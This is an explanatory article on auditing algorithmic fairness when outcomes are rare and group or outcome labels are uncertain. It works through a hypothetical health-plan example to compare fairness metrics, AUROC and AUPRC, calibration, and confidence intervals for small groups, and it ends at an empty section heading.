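# Auditing algorithmic fairness with rare outcomes and uncertain group and outcome labels

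## What a fairness audit computes and what data it needs

A fairness audit statistically compares how a decision system treats different groups of people, or how often it errs on them. The system might score loan applicants, select tax returns for examination or pick out patients for early treatment. The groups are usually defined by traits that anti-discrimination law protects, such as race or sex. In a well-known 2016 case, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants had been rated high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Such audits are a growing part of institutional oversight. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, mentions agencies that buy risk-scoring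 tools and firms that file under anti-discrimination rules.

For each person, the auditor needs the system's decision, a record of the person's protected group (the *group label*), and a record of what then happened to the person (the *outcome label*). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this kind of audit "oblivious" because it ignores the system's inputs and inner workings. Outsiders often have no other choice, since many owners of scores do not publish how the scores work.

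### The confusion matrix and the gaps

Within one group, each person either had the outcome that the model is meant to predict or did not, and the model either flagged the person or did not. A person who had the outcome is called a "positive", even when the outcome is an illness or a default. A true positive (TP) is a positive whom the model flagged, and a false negative (FN) is a positive whom it did not flag. A false positive (FP) is a flagged person without the outcome, and a true negative (TN) is an unflagged person without it. The numbers of people in these four categories form a *confusion matrix*. A fairness auditor keeps a separate matrix for each group, so two groups give eight counts (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024, *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*).

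A hypothetical health plan has 10,000 members, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. A model flags members for early treatment. Over a year, 2% of each group fall seriously ill. These members are the positives, and their share of the group is its *base rate*.

| | Ill, flagged (TP) | Ill, missed (FN) | Well, flagged (FP) | Well, not flagged (TN) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 128 | 32 | 392 | 7,448 | 8,000 |
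| Group B | 24 | 16 | 98 | 1,862 | 2,000 |

The usual fairness metrics are fractions computed from these counts. A *gap* is the difference between the two groups' fractions, in percentage points. For each metric, a gap of zero has its own name.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap | Name when the gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 6.5% | 6.1% | 0.4 | Demographic (or statistical) parity |
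| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 60% | 20 | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 5% | 0 | Predictive equality |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 24.6% | 19.7% | 4.9 | Predictive parity |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 94.7% | 94.3% | 0.4 | Accuracy equality |

The selection rate is the only one of the five metrics that an auditor can compute without outcome data. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which presents an open-source audit toolkit, separates it from the error-based metrics for that reason. Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, is also the easiest criterion to satisfy with unfair decisions. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could meet it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another at the same rate.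 When base rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor would fail it.

TPR and FPR avoid both objections because TPR compares ill members of A with ill members of B, and FPR compares well members of A with well members of B. A model that equalises both rates across groups satisfies *equalized odds*. PPV is the share of people flagged by the model who were really ill. In the health plan, the model misses 40% of ill members of group B and 20% of ill members of group A, but this difference barely affects accuracy because so few members are ill.

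Some auditors divide the two rates instead of subtracting them. The Aequitas toolkit compares each group with a reference group and lets the user set a tolerance, such as 0.8, based on the "80% rule" in American discrimination law. At that tolerance, with group A as the reference, group B passes on selection rate (0.94 of A's) but fails on TPR (0.75 of A's). Brzezinski and colleagues prefer differences, which always lie between −1 and 1 and lead to division by zero less often.

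### When the metrics conflict

A model generally cannot have a zero gap between groups on every metric. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that for any group with base rate p, FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPR and TPR cannot both match unless the model makes no false positives. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal PPV and equal TPR, the FPR would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. This explains how ProPublica could find unequal error rates while the developer, Northpointe, replied correctly that PPV was about equal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that state a probability. Such a score can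 be right on average at each value in both groups, while also giving positives the same average score in both groups and negatives the same average score in both groups, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A score that approximately meets these conditions must be close to one of those two cases. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that TPR and PPV can both be equal across groups with different base rates, but the FPR will then differ. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), only random selection achieves both demographic parity and equalized odds when base rates are unequal.

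The base rates in the invented health plan are equal, so this arithmetic cannot explain the 20-point TPR gap. It does explain the PPV gap, because under Chouldechova's formula, when two groups have the same base rate p and the same FPR, the group with the lower TPR must have the lower PPV.

Zero on all five lines would not certify the model as fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the two groups' data differ at all, a model that satisfies any finite list of criteria violates some further criterion. This holds even when base rates are equal. The proof constructs the further criterion mathematically, however, and it may not be one that anybody would care about.

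### Where a wrong label puts a person

The tables above assume that every label is present and correct. According to Tomar, most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, some people declined to give it, or some records are inconsistent. American lenders are not allowed to ask for race on credit-card, car-loan or student-loan applications. When group labels are missing, an auditor may infer them from surname and address, most often by a method called BISG.

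Outcome records can also be inaccurate or incomplete. In criminal justice, they usually show arrests, while the audit is meant to assess predictions of offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, found on two real data sets that even small biases in such records can call an audit's conclusions into question. Outcomes may also be missing, as when a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approved, a problem known as *selective labels*. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, found at least one of three problems in each of 14 data sets commonly used as fairness benchmarks: stand-in outcomes, people or outcomes missing from the data, and policies of the deciding firm that themselves affect the outcome.

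A wrong group label puts a person in the same cell of the other group's confusion matrix, while a wrong outcome label puts them in the wrong cell of their own group's matrix. Neither error changes the model's decision, so a flagged person is still counted as flagged.

| Error in the record | Moves | Metrics that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Member of A recorded in B | TP of A to TP of B, FN of A to FN of B, and so on | All five, in both groups |
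| Positive recorded as negative | TP to FP, FN to TN, within the group | TPR, FPR, PPV, accuracy |
| Negative recorded as positive | FP to TP, TN to FN, within the group | TPR, FPR, PPV, accuracy |
| Both labels wrong | For example, TP of A to FP of B | All five, in both groups |

The effect of a move depends on the size of the cell that receives it. Suppose the health plan's records wrongly list as ill 20 of group B's 1,862 true negatives, about one in a hundred. Group B's false negatives rise from 16 to 36, and its TPR falls from 60% to 40%. Its FPR rises only from 5.0% to 5.1%, and its selection rate and PPV do not change. Fawkes and colleagues computed how far each metric could shift under a given amount of error in the data and found a related pattern. Demographic parity was the most robust of the metrics they tested, and predictive parity was among the most fragile.

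### Sampling error, bias and partial identification

A measured gap can be wrong for reasons that call for different remedies.

*Sampling error* comes from having observed only some of the cases that could have occurred. Group B had 40 ill members this year, so each accounts for 2.5 points of its TPR, compared with 0.6 points for each of group A's 160. If the model had missed three more of the 40 by chance, group B's TPR would have been 52.5% and the gap 27.5 points. More data reduces this error. In a plan ten times as large, each ill member of group B would account for only a quarter of a point. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, arguing that the few numbers an audit needs can be estimated very accurately when group and outcome are "reasonably well balanced". The data here are far from balanced, because group B makes up a fifth of the members and has a base rate of 2%.

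*Bias*, in the statistical sense, is error that does not shrink as the data grow. The word can also mean unfair treatment. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) reserve "bias" for faulty measurement and call the differences between groups "disparities". Suppose the plan's records put a random 5% of group A, 400 people, into group B. About 8 of them are ill, and the model flagged 6.4 of those on average. Group B now appears to have 48 ill members and 30.4 true positives, a TPR of 63.3%, and the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.7. With a hundred times the data, the auditor would still get 16.7, but with a narrower margin of error. The recorded group B is now five-sixths true B and one-sixth A. *Contamination* models describe label error as this kind of mixing. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019)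 sets out a version in which each observed distribution is a weighted mixture of the true ones.

People mislabeled from a large group can thus make up much of a small group, even when the error rate is low. In experiments by Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), reported in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, errors in outcome labels also affected small groups more. The researchers left trained models unchanged, randomly flipped up to 30% of the outcome labels in the test data, and measured the change in calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On every data set, calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. The flips were equally likely for everyone, whereas real errors often depend on the group or the outcome, which makes their effect harder to predict.

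An auditor can correct a bias if its size is known. For example, an auditor who knows that a random sixth of the recorded group B belongs to A can solve 63.3 = 5/6 × TPR + 1/6 × 80 to find that group B's actual TPR is 60%. If the auditor knows only that the share is between zero and a sixth, the gap in TPR could be anywhere from 16.7 to 20 points.

That situation is called *partial identification*, where even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a range of possible answers. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines a quantity as partially identified when data and assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one. Manski's simplest case is missing outcomes. A larger sample brings more observed outcomes but also more missing ones, so the average can't be narrowed to a single value unless the auditor knows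 why some are missing. According to Manski, such problems require better data rather than more of the same kind.

The range can be very wide. Suppose the health plan holds no group labels, and the auditor knows from a separate survey only that 160 of the 200 ill members belong to A and 40 to B. The plan's records show that the model flagged 152 of the 200 and missed 48. The auditor cannot tell from these totals how many of the flagged members were in B. All 40 of B's ill members could be among the missed, which would make the TPR 0% in B and 95% in A. Or all 40 could be among the flagged, which would make it 100% in B and 70% in A. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 95 points against B to 30 points in its favour, and this range would be the same if every count were ten times larger.

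Kallus and colleagues prove the general version, for an auditor who has outcomes in one data set, group labels in another, and a *proxy* such as surname and address in both. Unless the proxy perfectly predicts either group membership or the decisions and outcomes, the data are consistent with a range of values for the gaps in selection rate, TPR and PPV. An informative proxy narrows the range. An added assumption can reduce it to a single value, for example that group membership is unrelated to the decision or the outcome among people with the same surname and address. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption too unrealistic for many real audits, since two or three proxies seldom capture everything that links race to a loan decision. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on the assumption, which the auditor can't test with either data set.

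## Choosing fairness metrics when one outcome is rare

The health plan's 20-point TPR gap adds only 0.4 points to the gap in accuracy. The size of that effect follows from writing accuracy as a weighted average, with π for the base rate:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

At a base rate of 2%, TPR has a weight of only 0.02 in accuracy. If the model found every ill member of A and none in B, and the FPRs were equal, the accuracy gap would be 2 points. A model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate in both groups, so it would have no gap and be more accurate than the plan's model.

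Errors of opposite kinds can also cancel out. If the model had wrongly flagged 90 well members of group B instead of 98, its accuracy would be exactly 94.7% in both groups, even though it would still miss the same 16 ill members.

### Differences and ratios

The same TPR gap can look moderate or large depending on how the auditor expresses it. The health plan's TPRs of 80% and 60% have a ratio of 0.75, but the shares of cases missed, 20% and 40%, have a ratio of 2. The Aequitas tolerance of 0.8 accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, so the TPR ratio narrowly fails and the missed-case ratio fails by a wide margin. If the TPRs were 90% and 80%, the TPR ratio would pass at 0.89, but the missed-case ratio would still be 2 and fail.

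Guides to fairness metrics do not always settle which of the two to use. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) presents all its group metrics as ratios. It defines equal opportunity by TPR but equalized odds by FPR and the missed share, so the health plan's missed patients would appear as a ratio of 0.75 in equal opportunity and 2 in equalized odds. Health researchers have the same problem when choosing whether to measure illness or its absence, and *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* advises decision-makers to use one definition when comparing situations.

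Whether a model has become fairer can depend on whether groups are compared by ratio or by difference. Suppose a new version of the plan's model misses 5% of ill members in A and 15% in B. The difference has fallen from 20 to 10 points, but the missed-case ratio has risen from 2 to 3. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, describe this pattern in disease statistics, where absolute and relative disparities can move in opposite directions when a disease becomes rarer or more common in both populations.

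A difference between two groups' rates has the advantage of being the same size whether the auditor counts hits or misses, but it still depends on how common the outcome is overall. *Race and Mortality Revisited* describes a hypothetical test in which lowering the pass mark shrinks the difference between two groups' pass rates from 17 percentage points to 8, although nothing about the test-takers has changed. Differences can also look trivial when both rates are low. FPRs of 0.1% and 0.3% are only 0.2 percentage points apart, but members of one group are three times as likely to face a false alarm. If the auditor reports both groups' rates, readers can calculate either the difference or the ratio.

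### How six metrics behave under imbalance

Brzezinski and colleagues examined the effect of rarity without using any particular model. They generated all 553,270,671 possible ways of distributing 56 people over the eight cells of two confusion matrices. For each, they computed the gaps in accuracy, selection rate, TPR, FPR, PPV and negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of unflagged people who are negatives. They compared the distribution of each gap at five levels of class imbalance, from 2 to 54 positives among the 56 people, and at five matching levels of group size. The six metrics fell into three pairs.

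| Property | Accuracy, selection rate | TPR, FPR | PPV, NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution at every class imbalance | No | No | No |
| Same distribution at every group ratio | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Many possible values at every ratio | Yes | No | No |
| Distribution symmetrical around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same distribution if positives and negatives swap shares | Yes | No | No |
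| Same distribution if the groups swap sizes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearly constant chance of a zero gap | Yes | No | No |
| When the gap is undefined | Only if a group is empty | Often with extreme group ratios; also with few positives (TPR) or few negatives (FPR) | Often with extreme group ratios |

The extreme case shows where these results come from. Two groups of 28 people each, with 2 positives in total, allow 7,834 pairs of confusion matrices. In 4,698 of these pairs, both positives are in the same group, so the other group's TPR is undefined because its denominator is zero. In the remaining 3,136, each group has one positive and a TPR of either 0% or 100%, so the gap can only be −100, 0 or 100 percentage points. It is zero in half of these 3,136 pairs. Brzezinski and colleagues call a zero gap "perfect fairness", but with so few positives it can easily arise by chance.

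They tested the pattern on UCI Adult, a standard data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. They drew subsets of 1,100 people and varied either the share of high earners or the share of women from 1% to 99%, holding the other at 50%. On each subset they trained six common types of classifier with default settings, repeating this over 50 random splits into training and test data. The gaps in accuracy and selection rate were the most stable as the share of high earners changed. The TPR gap became unstable when high earners were rare, and the FPR gap when they were very common. The PPV and NPV gaps were the least stable. Varying the share of women made much less difference.

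The experiment cannot fully separate the metrics' behaviour from the models'. At a 1% share, a subset contained 11 high earners, and only three or four of them went into the test data. The models also had very few to learn from. On average, the random forest identified 3% of the high earners and logistic regression identified 4%. If a model misses nearly all positives in both groups, its TPR gap will be small even though it performs badly for both.

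The enumeration can be criticised for treating all confusion matrices as equally likely, including those of models too poor for anyone to use. Brzezinski and colleagues reply that this requires fewer assumptions than any alternative. They add that standards for an adequate model vary between applications, and that a model working on a stream of data can perform badly for a while after a sudden change. Their reply is a good defence of the findings about undefined and possible values, which follow from the arithmetic whatever the model, but a weaker one of the "chance" of perfect fairness, which is a share of hypothetical matrices and may be far from how often real audits find no gap.

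They also concede that using only 56 people may exaggerate undefined values and zero gaps, though they maintain that the properties in the table hold at any size. For comparison, the health plan has 160 positives in A and 40 in B, and the TPR gap is zero in only 41 of the 6,601 possible combinations of hits, or 0.6%. The number of positives in each group therefore matters more than their percentage. A base rate of 2% means one positive in a group of 50 and 2,000 in a group of 100,000.

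Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that the gaps in accuracy and selection rate are the most reliable fairness metrics for imbalanced data. These gaps are numerically stable because they average over the whole group, but for the same reason, the patients the plan missed barely affect them. An auditor concerned about missed illness who chose accuracy for its stability would overlook the main problem.

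### PPV and rebalanced test sets

Chouldechova's formula can be rearranged to give PPV directly. People who are ill and flagged make up TPR × π of a group, and people who are well and flagged make up FPR × (1 − π), so

PPV = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

PPV is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or 24.6%, for group A and 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.049), or 19.7%, for group B. Most flagged people in both groups are well, despite an FPR of only 5%, because well people outnumber ill people 49 to 1. A PPV gap can also arise without any difference in error rates. If group B had A's TPR and FPR but a base rate of 1%, its PPV would be 13.9%, 10.7 percentage points below A's.

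When an outcome is rare, developers often test models on data with equal numbers of positives and negatives. To build such a set from the health plan, an auditor could keep every ill member and randomly draw 160 well members from A and 40 from B. On average, the gaps would change as follows.

| Metric | Gap at the real 2% base rate | A and B after rebalancing | Gap after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
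| TPR | 20 | 80%, 60% | 20 |
| FPR | 0 | 5%, 5% | 0 |
| PPV | 4.9 | 94.1%, 92.3% | 1.8 |
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 87.5%, 77.5% | 10 |
| Selection rate | 0.4 | 42.5%, 32.5% | 10 |

TPR and FPR stay the same because each is computed within one outcome class, although group B's FPR is now estimated from only 40 people. The other metrics combine the classes, so their gaps between groups change with the mix of outcomes. An auditor could halve the apparent unfairness in PPV, or multiply it by 25 in accuracy, without changing the model.

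Reweighting reverses the effect. Each well member in the rebalanced set stands for 49 in the plan, so the auditor counts each one 49 times and each ill member once. Group B's two expected false positives become 98, and its PPV returns to 24 / (24 + 98), or 19.7%. In general, if a group has base rate π and positives make up a share s of its test data, each positive gets a weight of π/s and each negative (1 − π)/(1 − s). The auditor must use each group's own base rate, because a shared rate would erase any real difference between the groups. Reweighting also assumes that the test set is a random draw within each group and outcome, since a sample of only the most obvious cases of illness would distort TPR itself.

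*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) tested diabetes predictions on such a balanced set, although about 11.6% of Americans have the disease. The paper warns that its PPV may be too high. Balancing also affects the selection-rate gap it reports, but not the TPR gap.

### Areas under curves

Many models produce a score, which is turned into a flag by setting a threshold. Each threshold gives a different TPR, FPR and PPV. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds, and the area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. The precision-recall curve plots PPV ("precision") against TPR ("recall"), and the area under it is AUPRC. Random scores have an AUROC of about 0.5 and an AUPRC of about the base rate,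 which is 2% in the health plan.

Many researchers recommend AUPRC for rare outcomes, arguing that AUROC makes models look too good when negatives are plentiful. If the plan's model wrongly flagged 98 more members of group B, its FPR there, which AUROC uses, would rise from 5% to 10%, while its PPV, which AUPRC uses, would fall from 19.7% to 10.9%. *VAE-Inf* (2026) also recommends AUPRC, and *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), on chest X-rays, measures fairness by the difference in AUPRC between groups.

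Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that using AUPRC for imbalanced data confuses the quality of a model with the composition of the data. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed constant, while its AUPRC changed drastically with the share of positives. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not remove this dependence. A fairness audit that compares AUPRC between groups with different base rates can therefore find a gap even if the model ranks people equally well in both.

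One alternative is to replace precision with *precision gain*, (PPV − π) / ((1 − π) × PPV), where π is the base rate. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) includes a modified curve that uses this metric. By Chouldechova's formula, precision gain equals 1 − FPR/TPR, so the base rate cancels out. Precision gain is 0.94 for group A and 0.92 for group B.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, identify a separate danger in using AUPRC to choose between models. They prove that AUROC averages the FPR over thresholds set at the positives' scores, while AUPRC first divides each FPR by the share of people flagged at that threshold. AUPRC therefore gives more weight to errors among high scores. If a model scores a healthy person just above an ill one, swapping their scores raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises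 AUPRC more near the top.

This can favour a group with a higher base rate, since more of its members tend to have high scores. McDermott and colleagues prove that if a model's scores are perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, then as that base rate approaches zero, the swap that most improves AUPRC almost certainly involves two members of the other group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly made 15 slightly shuffled versions of the scores and kept the best one. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. The effect was milder on four real data sets. Results were mixed where base rates were similar, but the bias grew as base rates diverged. The theorem describes an extreme case, and the health plan's base rates are equal, so they give no reason to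 expect the effect there.

McDermott and colleagues still prefer AUPRC when false positives are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when choosing molecules for expensive drug trials. They found 424 papers with the claim that AUPRC is generally better when classes are imbalanced, 167 of which gave no citation for it.

AUROC also has weaknesses. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that random predictions averaged an AUROC of 0.5 at every level of imbalance, but a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance when the imbalance was extreme. AUROC also includes thresholds that nobody would use. Richardson and colleagues suggest computing the area only where the FPR is low. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject such partial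 areas because the tolerable FPR depends on the base rate and the TPR. They defend the full AUROC as a measure of ranking, but note that no AUROC value proves a model is useful.

Computing AUROC separately for each group also leaves out comparisons between groups. If the plan's model lowered every score in group B by the same amount, B's AUROC would not change, but fewer of its ill members would pass a common threshold. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose counting every pair of a positive and a negative in which at least one person belongs to the group. They tested this on a heart-disease risk equation with 166,088 patients, 1.8% of whom developed the disease. AUROC within groups was almost the same for Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, at 0.781 and 0.777, but the new measure gave 0.710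 and 0.785. A version that also used the timing of the disease was higher for Hispanic patients, at 0.841 against 0.775. The measure can therefore show that ranking across groups differs, but an auditor would need to examine the pairs in more detail to find out whom the difference harms.

### Calibration by group

A score is calibrated within a group if, among members with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% have the outcome, and the same holds at every other risk level. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) focuses on this form of fairness in clinical risk models. Calibration matters most when a doctor or official reads the score itself and needs it to mean the same risk in every group.

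*Expected calibration error*, a common summary of calibration, is the average gap between predicted and actual risk across bins of people with similar scores, weighted by bin size. When the outcome is rare, nearly everyone is in the low-risk bins. Only 6.1% of group B is above the plan's threshold, so overstating these members' risk by 10 points would add 0.6 points to the average. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit method for clinical models, therefore also reports the largest gap in any bin. It computes the average using two binning methods because the choice of method can bias the result.

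Van Calster and colleagues describe a simpler check, the ratio of observed to expected cases. If the predicted risks in group B added up to 30 cases, the 40 observed would give a ratio of 1.33, a sign that the model understates the group's risk. A well-calibrated model can still have a TPR gap. A model that gave every member a risk of 2% would be calibrated in both groups but useless for finding ill people. If the plan had less informative records for group B, a calibrated score could give a high risk to a smaller share of that group's ill members.

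### Choosing by harm and rarity

The choice of metric should start with how errors could harm the people affected. Saleiro and colleagues advise auditors to focus on false positives when an intervention is very expensive or could hurt people, and on false negatives when it mainly helps them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise links equal false positive rates to detention decisions, and equal false negative rates to screening tests that lead to a further check.

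| Harm at issue | Metric to compare | Precaution when positives are rare |
|---|---|---|
| People who need help are missed | TPR | Count the positives in the smallest group |
| People are detained or investigated without cause | FPR | Report the ratio and number of people as well as the difference |
| A flag or score means different things in different groups | PPV or calibration | Use each group's real base rate, and check calibration near the threshold |
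| A group receives less of a benefit, regardless of need | Selection rate | Do not treat a small gap as evidence that few positives are missed |
| A model ranks people before anyone has set a threshold | AUROC, within and across groups | Avoid AUPRC if base rates differ |

For assistive programmes, Saleiro and colleagues also suggest the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who are positives. This metric is a poor choice for the health plan if the auditor reports differences between groups, because the rate is 0.4% in group A and 0.9% in group B, a gap of less than half a point.

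When misses and false alarms both matter, the auditor can weigh them explicitly. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for ovarian cancer. Doctors often use a 10% risk threshold, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one on a malignant tumour. To apply the same ratio to the health plan, the auditor subtracts one-ninth of the false positives from the true positives. The result is 84.4 for A's 160 ill members and 13.1 for B's 40, or 53 and 33 per 100 ill members. Medical statisticians call this kind of measure *net benefit* and usually express it per person in the population.

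Once the auditor has chosen a metric, rarity affects how much data the audit needs and how precise the estimate can be. For the health plan, the harm is untreated illness and the metric is TPR, so the finding depends on group B's 40 ill members, however many well members the plan has. If 40 is too few for a firm conclusion, the auditor should still report the TPR gap, with its margin of error, because the accuracy gap, though more precise, doesn't measure how often each group's ill members are missed.

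## Estimating a gap from few positive cases

The health plan's TPR gap of 20 points comes from one year's patients, and another year would have produced a different figure. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary. If the groups have true positive rates p_A and p_B and numbers of positives n_A and n_B, the standard error of the gap is

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B).

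For the plan, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/160 + 0.6 × 0.4/40), or about 8.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 3.6 to 36.4 points. If an auditor repeated the calculation in many comparable years, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the data fit a true gap of 4 points about as well as one of 36.

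Most of the uncertainty comes from group B. Its 40 ill members contribute 0.006 of the 0.007 under the square root, so even with unlimited data on group A, the standard error would be 7.7 points.

### How many positives an audit needs

To plan an audit, an auditor can solve the formula for the number of positives needed to estimate one group's TPR to within a margin m, which is 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m². For group B, with a TPR near 60% and a margin of 5 points, that is about 369 positives. At a base rate of 2%, group B would need about 18,450 members to have that many positives, nine times as many members as it has. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of positives needed.

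Estimating the gap itself to within 5 points takes slightly more data, because group A's TPR is also uncertain. The whole planned sample would have to be nearly 11 times as large.

The same arithmetic gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true gap that an audit has a good chance (usually 80%) of distinguishing from zero. It is about 2.8 standard errors, or 23 points for the plan. The audit would therefore probably have detected a true gap of 20 points, but it could easily have missed one.

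In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) give an example with a more common outcome. The smaller group makes up 20% of the data, 20% of the cases in each group are positive, and the TPRs are 95% and 90%. To have a 95% chance of estimating the 5-point gap to within 1 point, an auditor needs at least 96,000 labelled cases. At the health plan's base rate, the auditor would need nearly a million. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers also drew samples of 50 to 200 labelled cases from four real data sets. Many of the estimated TPR gaps were two or three times too large, and a sizeable share had the wrong sign.

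### When the normal approximation fails

The interval above assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. That assumption fails when a group has few positives or when its rate is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a small group has five ill members and the model flags all five. The formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though five patients are too few to rule out a lower rate.

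The *Wilson interval* avoids this by including the true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising, using the standard error that each candidate rate implies. Robert Newcombe's method combines two Wilson intervals into one interval for the gap between two rates. A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior distribution, often one that treats every rate as equally likely, and updates it with the counts. The *bootstrap* resamples the observed cases with replacement thousands of times and recomputes the rate each time. It is useful for metrics with no simple formula, but its resamples can't contain a miss if the original sample has none.

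| 95% interval | Group B's TPR (24 of 40) | TPR when 5 of 5 are flagged | Gap between A and B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 44.8% to 75.2% | 100% to 100% | 3.6 to 36.4 |
| Wilson (Newcombe for the gap) | 44.6% to 73.7% | 56.6% to 100% | 4.7 to 36.3 |
| Bootstrap | about 45% to 75% | 100% to 100% | about 4 to 36 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 44.5% to 73.7% | 54.1% to 99.6% | 4.5 to 36.3 |

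The choice barely matters with 40 positives but matters a great deal with five. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cautious rule for gaps in selection rate. It uses the normal approximation only if the group and the rest of the population each contain at least 30 people with each decision, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. Applied to TPR, the rule would require the Bayesian interval here, because group B has only 24 hits and 16 misses.

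All four methods treat cases as independent. In the hospital readmission audit in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), two racial groups had 43 and 31 readmitted encounters, from only 38 and 24 patients. With such data, an auditor should bootstrap by resampling patients rather than encounters, or the interval will be too narrow.

Some groups are too small for a significance test to detect even the most extreme disparity. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, for the result to be significant at the 5% level, because 35 applicants who each had a 10% chance of success would all fail about 2.5% of the time. They also retrained a model on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data and compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 points. For one small group, the threshold indicated unfairness in about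 half of the splits, while the test gave the same result in all of them. In large groups, however, a significance test can detect gaps too small to matter.

### The largest gap among many groups

Auditors who compare more than two groups often report the difference between the highest and lowest rates. This difference is biased upward because chance helps determine which groups have the highest and lowest observed rates. Suppose the plan's 200 ill members belonged to ten groups of 20, and the model's true TPR was 76% in every group. The largest observed gap would still average about 29 points, more than the 20-point gap between A and B. With ten times the data, it would average about 9 points. The gap between A and B does not have this bias, provided that the auditor chose the two groups and the direction of the subtraction in advance.

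Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the variance. In simulations, all six overstated the true differences. When they divided 5,000 people evenly into more and more groups, the overstatement grew. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

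Their correction applies to the variance of the rates across groups. The observed variance is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. Subtracting an estimate of the second part therefore removes the bias:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of p(1 − p)/n over the groups.

Bootstrap intervals need a further correction because each redrawn sample adds noise to what is already in the data. Lum and colleagues roughly double the amount subtracted from the variance computed from each redrawn sample. In simulations with 100 groups of equal size and equal true performance, nominal 95% intervals with no correction or a single correction never contained the true variance of zero, while 99.7% of the double-corrected intervals did. On the UCI Adult income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate by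 race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

This does not correct the largest gap itself. An auditor who wants to report it can shuffle the group labels among the positives many times, recompute the largest gap each time, and check whether the observed gap is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

### Pooling information across groups

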